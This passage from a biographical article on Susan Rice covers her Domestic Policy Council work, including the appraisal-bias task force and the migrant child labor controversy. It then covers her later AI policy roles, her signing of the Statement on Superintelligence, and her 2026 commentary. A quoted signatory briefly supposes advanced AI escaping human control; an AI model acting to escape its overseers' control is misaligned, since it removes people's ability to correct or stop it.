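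The DPC's director has to work through the agencies that hold the powers and the money, because the DPC runs no programs and cannot give departments legal orders. Its staff turn a presidential promise into a draft order or a list of tasks, bring the agencies together, set deadlines and take disputes to the president when nobody else can settle them. The agencies then write the rules, award the grants and enforce the law. Rice had done similar coordinating work at the NSC, which was probably the best argument for appointing her.

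### The task force on home appraisals

The Interagency Task Force on Property Appraisal and Valuation Equity (PAVE) is a good example of how this worked. Before lending on a house, a bank usually orders an appraisal, an independent estimate of its market value. The appraiser compares the house with similar ones sold recently, and has some freedom in choosing which sales to use and how to weigh them. If the estimate is below the agreed price, the buyer may need a larger down payment, the seller may have to accept less, or the sale may fall through. Appraisers can then use a lower sale price as a comparison for other houses nearby, so one underestimate can affect a whole neighborhood.

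The PAVE Task Force's *Action Plan to Advance Property Appraisal and Valuation Equity* cites figures from Freddie Mac, a government-backed mortgage company. Appraisals fell below the contract price in 7.4 percent of purchases in mostly white neighborhoods, 12.5 percent in majority-Black ones and 15.4 percent in majority-Latino ones. The difference alone does not prove discrimination, because buyers sometimes agree to pay more than a house is worth. But some individual cases were hard to explain without discrimination. Tenisha Tate-Austin's family had a white friend stand in for them at a second appraisal, which was roughly $500,000 higher than the first.

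Biden announced the task force on June 1, 2021, the centennial of the Tulsa Race Massacre. He told it to establish the causes and extent of appraisal bias and recommend remedies. Rice chaired it with Marcia Fudge, the secretary of housing and urban development (HUD). It included thirteen agencies and offices, among them the Federal Reserve, the Justice Department and the main mortgage regulators. According to HUD's *About PAVE*, the members first met in August 2021 and consulted more than 150 appraisers, lenders, advocacy groups and philanthropies.

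On March 23, 2022, Rice and Fudge released a plan with 21 action items. Most of them needed no new law, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Action Plan to Address Racial and Ethnic Bias* (2022). Agencies promised to train appraisers in fair housing law, make it easier for borrowers to challenge a low valuation, and lower the barriers to entering a profession that was about 97 percent white. Regulators agreed to include a nondiscrimination standard in a planned rule on software that estimates home values. The agencies also promised to draft legislation to change how the appraisal industry is governed.

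A year later, much of the progress was preparatory. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Tackles Racial and Ethnic Bias in Home Valuations* (2023) listed HUD's draft guidance on challenging valuations and the federal Appraisal Subcommittee's first hearing, which was about appraisal bias. It also listed $54 million for fair housing groups, which could use the money to test for appraisal bias, among other things. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) had also published national appraisal statistics for the first time, which let outsiders check whether anything was changing.

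Those statistics improved. FHFA's *Have Property Valuation Inequalities Diminished in Black and Hispanic/Latino Neighborhoods?* compared appraisals from 2013 to mid-2021 with those from spring 2022 to the end of 2023. The gap in low appraisals between majority-white and majority-Black neighborhoods narrowed from 6.0 to 3.8 percentage points, and the gap for Latino neighborhoods narrowed from 8.3 to 5.1. Part of the narrowing came from an increase in low appraisals in white neighborhoods, which did not help Black or Latino homeowners. The agency's statisticians did not adjust for differences between borrowers and said they could not tell whether the plan had caused the change. Mortgage rates had also risen sharply in 2022, and new research had drawn attention to the problem.

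In April 2024 the White House's *President Biden Announces Key Progress* (2024) reported that the gap had shrunk by more than 40 percent since the administration took action. That fits FHFA's figures for minority neighborhoods as a whole, where the gap fell from 5.4 to 3.1 points, but the declines for majority-Black and majority-Latino neighborhoods were slightly below 40 percent. The National Association of Real Estate Brokers instead compared appraised values. After adjusting for housing quality, location and other factors, it found a median of $299,572 in Black neighborhoods and $430,915 in white ones in 2023, according to the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Report Finds a 30 Percent Racial Gap in Median Appraised Home Values* (2024). This gap had narrowed over the previous decade but widened from 2022 to 2023.

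The task force relied on existing powers, which let it act without Congress but also made its results easy to undo. HUD issued its final guidance on challenging valuations in 2024, after Rice had left, and the Trump administration rescinded it in March 2025. That July, HUD also announced the end of the task force. ABA Banking Journal's *HUD reverses Biden-era policies on appraisal review, disbands task force* (2025) reported that Secretary Scott Turner called its requirements a "tangle of red tape". Lenders may keep some of the review practices anyway. Bloomberg Law's *Mortgage Lenders Ignore Trump's Rollback on Appraisal Reviews* (2025) described one midsized lender where almost a quarter of customers who disputed an appraisal turned out to be right.

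### Equity, guns, health and policing

Rice's clearest formal responsibility was racial equity. On his first day in office, Biden ordered agencies to look for barriers that kept minorities, disabled people, rural residents and others from using federal programs, and he told the DPC director to coordinate the work. More than 90 agencies published plans in April 2022. A second order, in February 2023, required new plans every year and put Rice in charge of a steering committee. Trump revoked both orders in January 2025.

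The DPC helped prepare a series of executive actions on guns. The best known is a 2022 rule, written by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, that requires serial numbers and background checks for the kits used to build untraceable "ghost guns". The Supreme Court upheld it in 2025. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of June 2022 went further. It tightened checks on buyers under 21 and gave states money to take guns from people whom a court considers dangerous. But a small group of senators negotiated the law after the massacres in Buffalo and Uvalde, so Rice had at most a supporting part in it.

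It is harder to tell how much Rice contributed to the gains in health coverage. A record 16.3 million people signed up for insurance through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces for 2023, probably mainly because Congress had approved larger subsidies in 2021 and extended them in 2022. The Treasury also changed a rule that had denied subsidies to many workers' families. Rice's staff coordinated such work among the agencies but did not control the money.

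Rice had a more direct role in police reform. Talks in Congress on a police reform bill failed in September 2021, and the DPC began drafting an executive order instead. When a draft leaked in January 2022, police organizations objected to its tone and its limits on the use of force. Rice and her staff reopened discussions with them while also negotiating with civil rights groups. Biden signed the order on May 25, 2022, two years after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd, and both sides attended. The order restricted chokeholds and unannounced raids by federal officers and created a national database of police misconduct. Biden could not impose the same rules on state and local police, who do most of the country's policing. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

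### Immigration and the warnings about child labor

Rice had wide influence over immigration policy, although the departments of Homeland Security and Health and Human Services (HHS) carried it out. Press accounts of White House debates described her as one of the officials who worried that relaxing controls too quickly would bring more people to the border. In January 2023 the administration began admitting up to 30,000 people a month from Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela if they had a sponsor in the United States, while sending many who crossed illegally back to Mexico. Advocates for migrants objected that this turned away people with a legal right to seek asylum.

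The most damaging criticism of her tenure came from an investigation into children who crossed the border alone. More than 250,000 arrived in two years. HHS must shelter them and check the adults, known as sponsors, who offer to take them in. In 2021 the shelters were so crowded that HHS loosened some checks and told its staff to work faster. White House aides thought children were better off with an adult than in a shelter, while experienced HHS employees warned that some sponsors intended to put the children to work. Thousands ended up in dangerous and illegal jobs, including night shifts in slaughterhouses.

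On April 17, 2023, The New York Times reported that Rice had pressed to move migrant children out of shelters more quickly while her team was receiving signs of exploitation (Dreier, 2023, *As Migrant Children Were Put to Work, U.S. Ignored Warnings*). In the summer of 2021, HHS managers wrote a memo about growing reports of children working alongside their sponsors. Two people familiar with the conversations said that Rice's team received the memo and that she was told about its contents. Six current and former staff members said the team also heard about a large group of children sent to one city in Alabama, where officials were looking into whether they worked in poultry plants. In 2022, HHS briefed her staff for months on a cleaning company that employed more than 100 children in meatpacking plants.

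Dreier also obtained a 2021 memo with a handwritten comment by Rice. Advocates believed that a pandemic-era border closure was driving parents to send their children alone. "This is BS," Rice wrote, blaming "our generosity to UCs", meaning unaccompanied children. The note shows her frustration with the policy, but not whether she knew that children were working.

The White House denied the main claims. Its deputy press secretary, Andrew Bates, said that Rice "did not see the memo and was not made aware of its contents". A spokeswoman denied that senior officials had known about the Alabama case or that Rice felt constrained by the law protecting these children. White House officials argued that the departments had not marked their reports as urgent or made clear how large the problem was. Tyler Moran, then Biden's senior adviser on migration, said the White House relied on the agencies "to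 let us know when things were really a problem".

Bates also said that officials had not known child labor was increasing until the Times wrote about it in February 2023. This is hard to believe, because the Labor Department had described its investigations in weekly reports to the White House, and its own spokeswoman said the White House had known of the increase. There is strong evidence that warnings reached Rice's staff, but weaker evidence that she personally knew of the 2021 memo, since that claim rests on two unnamed people whom the White House contradicted. Even so, noticing that reports from several departments described the same problem was a large part of her job.

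The conservative Washington Examiner's *The Biden administration knew it was creating a child migrant labor crisis* named Rice among the officials who knew, but it went beyond the evidence in saying the administration "did nothing". Labor Department inspectors had been pursuing employers since at least 2022. Dreier's series won the 2024 Pulitzer Prize for Investigative Reporting.

On April 24, 2023, a week after the article appeared, Biden announced that Rice would leave. There is no good evidence that the article forced her out, though some connected the two because of the timing. She had already served more than two years in a demanding post. Biden praised her determination and her work on health care, gun violence and immigration. Her critics pointed to the border and the working children, and advocates for migrants faulted her for supporting restrictions they had expected Biden to end.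 On May 25 the administration released a national strategy against antisemitism that Rice had helped prepare. She left the next day, and Neera Tanden succeeded her.

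## Artificial intelligence and other public roles, 2023–2026

On May 4, 2023, three weeks before Rice left the DPC, Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the risks of AI. The White House (2023) listed Rice among the ten officials who took part. The group discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, and how to verify that the systems were safe and protect them from attackers. The executives agreed that more safeguards were needed, but promised only to keep working with the administration.

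On July 21, seven companies made more definite promises, all voluntary. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) counted eight commitments, none of them binding. The companies would have people inside and outside the company test their systems before release, and would share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect their model weights, the numbers that determine what a trained model does, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted that this meant treating the weights as core intellectual property. The companies also promised to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, develop watermarks for AI-generated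 sound and images, and publish reports on what their systems could and could not do. The last two promises were to study AI's harms to society and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

WIRED later credited Rice with helping to forge this agreement, but the public record supports only a smaller role. She attended the May meeting, which dealt with testing, security and transparency, later the main subjects of the commitments. But the White House attributed no proposal to her, and she had been gone for eight weeks when it announced the deal. In June, officials had said that the office of Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, was leading the work. Coordinating such efforts had been Rice's job, so she may well have done more in private before she left.

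The administration presented the commitments as a first step, and in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* it promised an executive order and said it would seek bipartisan legislation. The October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Congress passed no comparable law, so companies could break most of their promises without penalty. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded sixteen companies that had signed by 2024. OpenAI scored 83 percent overall, but the average score for protecting model weights was only 17 percent. The grades relied on companies' disclosures, and a company may have good security that it doesn't describe. Outsiders still had little means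 of checking the promise to protect model weights, which was the one closest to Rice's later work.

### Stanford, RAND and competition with China

Rice returned to Stanford on April 1, 2024, as a visiting fellow at the Freeman Spogli Institute, the university's center for international studies. The institute's *Ambassador Susan E. Rice Appointed the Bernard and Susan Liautaud Visiting Fellow* named AI governance as her focus. The fellowship usually goes to former heads of state and senior policymakers, and a former president of Mongolia had held it before. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI gave her a second fellowship alongside Michael Kratsios, who had been chief technology officer in Trump's first administration. Both were to work on AI's effects on global politics (Stanford HAI, 2024). Kratsios returned to the White House in 2025 as Trump's science adviser.

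She also became a senior adviser to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. A 2024 Department of Defense biography describes her focus there as the national security and geopolitical implications of AI. It lists the RAND post as current and both Stanford fellowships as past.

On a panel at Stanford in June 2024, Rice said she expected China to catch up with American AI either by adapting the best open models, which anyone can download, or by stealing the secrets of closed ones. According to WIRED, she worried that the United States was lagging on security. She conceded that tighter security could slow American companies down.

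There was good reason to worry about theft. Three months earlier, federal prosecutors had charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Shortly before the panel, RAND had published *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which described 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the data center. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, argued on the same panel that stealing a model would cost China far less than building one.

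The drawback Rice conceded is also real. A company that wants to keep out a foreign intelligence service has to give fewer employees access to the weights, vet them more carefully and isolate the computers they use, all of which slows research. But a company whose weights are stolen loses much of its lead at once, so some delay is probably worth accepting. Better security can't keep open models from China, because their developers give the weights away. The government would have to restrict publication, which would also keep the models from American universities and small companies.

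Events have supported only part of her warning about open models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's open models for intelligence work. When Rice spoke, it seemed likely that Chinese developers would mostly copy American models, rather than the reverse. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's best public model from the previous month, and American companies have since built products on Chinese models.

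### The Statement on Superintelligence

Rice was among the first signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter released on October 22, 2025, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable, and the public strongly supported building it.

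The letter does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, how to measure public support, or who would impose and enforce the prohibition. Its stated purpose is to publicize how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so it is better understood as a declaration than as a draft law. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, interpreted the letter narrowly, as ruling out any step with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under present conditions.

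The institute released a poll with the letter. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that 64 percent of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the current, unregulated development of advanced AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people can reject the status quo for many reasons, and some of the 95 percent presumably had no opinion. The 64 percent figure better measures support for the letter Rice signed.

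More than 700 people had signed the letter at its launch, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed. In its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute asked who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter. The institute's list of open letters now gives 134,015 signatures. Most come from members of the public, including some 5,000 from another group's petition, so the total is a better measure of the campaign's reach than of expert opinion.

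Rice does not seem to have explained publicly why she signed. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), quotes eleven other signatories on their reasons. Of these, Jon Wolfsthal has the background closest to hers; he handled arms control on the NSC staff when she ran it. He wrote that developers must not release a technology as capable and lethal as humanity until they know that it cannot escape human control. Rice may have had similar reasons, but having worked with Wolfsthal is not evidence that she did.

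Sixteen months before she signed, Rice had worried about how to stay ahead of China. The two positions can seem contradictory, because a country that stops short of superintelligence might be overtaken by one that does not. Whether they are contradictory depends on what the prohibition covers and whom it binds.

If the prohibition covers only the last steps toward superintelligence, the United States could keep competing in almost everything else, including military systems, cyber defense and medicine. Several signatories took this view. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted rapid development of powerful AI tools but not of autonomous machines smarter than humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. An American lead might make a prohibition easier to keep, because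 a country that is well ahead can wait for scientists to agree. Security against theft would help the United States both compete and maintain the prohibition, since a thief with the weights of a nearly superintelligent model could ignore the prohibition and finish the work.

The conflict is much harder to avoid if only the United States stops. Superintelligence could give whoever built it a decisive military and economic advantage, and China would then gain most from American restraint. The line between a permitted tool and a forbidden step may also be hard to see, especially when AI systems help to design their successors, and a government determined to stay ahead would be tempted to keep moving it. Sebastian Mallaby made a related argument on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026). He thinks American policymakers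 want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, but that these goals partly conflict. The letter's second condition would come close to giving the public a veto.

So the positions fit together best if China accepts the same limits and other governments can check that it keeps them. Rice had worked on such agreements in government, with mixed results. Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges, but the sanctions on North Korea depended on governments that were reluctant to enforce them. For AI, inspectors could look for the large data centers needed to train the most powerful models, but a model's weights fit on ordinary storage drives and are easy to hide. The letter proposes no such agreement, and Rice has not said whether she had one in mind. She may also have changed her mind about the race, since AI advanced a good deal between the panel and the letter.

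### Nvidia and the interview of December 2026

By late 2026, the dispute over China and AI had come to center on Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for selling more of them there. On December 1, 2026, House lawmakers questioned him in private for hours.

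One subject was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that American officials had investigated over possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang denied giving confidential information to one of its executives, Alice Huang, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). He also told lawmakers he did not believe a woman he had dated was a Chinese spy, according to Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026). The senior Republicans on two House committees suggested they were not satisfied. The chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness" to the risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

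Three days later Rice discussed the testimony for about twenty minutes with Anthony Coley, a former Justice Department spokesman, on a program from the liberal outlet The Contrarian. According to The Contrarian's *Dr. Susan Rice Dissects Jensen Huang, China’s Future* (2026), she explained why the testimony illustrated "unprecedented security failures". Because the questioning was private, she was presumably relying on Huang's published opening statement and on what lawmakers told reporters. The description of his appearance as disastrous and "borderline comical" is the outlet's, not Rice's.

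The interview extends the concern she raised at Stanford in 2024, when she talked about models and trade secrets that China could copy. The questions to Huang were about chips, which China has to buy or smuggle. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because somebody must physically ship them. But export controls work only if the seller knows who its customers are and cares where the chips end up, so a chief executive's attitude matters a great deal.

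Rice and Coley also talked at length about the dangers of advanced AI, prompted by a recent address to Congress by Senator Bernie Sanders. More than a year after signing the letter, she was still discussing the technology's risks alongside competition with China. The outlet's summary does not describe her view of those dangers or mention a prohibition.

### The war with Iran

Rice has often criticized the second Trump administration. In 2026 she mainly criticized the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28. In August she called it a "strategic failure" in an interview with Ben Meiselas, a co-founder of the anti-Trump media network MeidasTouch. She argued that the war had killed Americans, used up scarce munitions and raised costs for families without achieving its stated aims (Meiselas, 2026, *Obama’s Former National Security Adviser Just Told Us This About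 Trump*).

Her larger argument was about deterrence. She said China and Russia had watched the two countries throw "the military kitchen sink at Iran" and fail, and had seen Trump make threats and then back down. She thought he was alienating the allies on whom American power depends, including Canada, South Korea and the Europeans. She believed a later administration could repair those relationships, but only with patience and humility.

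Rice had a personal stake in the issue, because Trump had abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal she had helped coordinate, and the war resulted in part from the policy he chose instead. Her claim about deterrence is also hard to test. Beijing may have noticed the depleted stockpiles, but it also saw a president willing to use force on a very large scale. The munitions shortage is a more concrete problem, because weapons fired at Iran are not available for a war over Taiwan.

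She also warned of "generational" damage to the armed forces, which she blamed on the removal of experienced senior officers and a failure to prepare for the technologies that will shape future wars. The second complaint suggests that she still wanted the American military to compete in new technology, which is compatible with the narrow reading of the letter she had signed.

### Netflix and the Defense Policy Board

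Rice returned in September 2023 to the board of Netflix, which she had left to join the Biden administration. In February 2026 she said on the podcast of Preet Bharara, a former federal prosecutor, that companies that had given in to Trump should not expect Democrats to forgive and forget once back in power, and that they would be held accountable. Her critics took the remarks as a threat of political revenge because she complained about companies abandoning their principles as well as skirting the law.

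Trump demanded on social media that Netflix fire her immediately or "pay the consequences". He had considerable leverage because the Justice Department was reviewing Netflix's proposed purchase of the studios and streaming business of Warner Bros. Discovery. His demand was an example of the pressure on companies that Rice had been describing.

Netflix kept Rice on its board. It gave up the purchase at the end of February, but the immediate reason was that it declined to match a higher offer from Paramount Skydance. In June, shareholders re-elected Rice along with the company's other candidates to serve until the 2027 annual meeting, according to TheWrap's *Netflix’s Jay Hoag Takes Over as Board Chairman* (2026).

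By 2024 Rice was a member of the Defense Policy Board, a group of outside experts, many of them former officials, who advise the secretary of defense on long-term policy. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory boards, including this board's. Biographies that still list her as a member are out of date.
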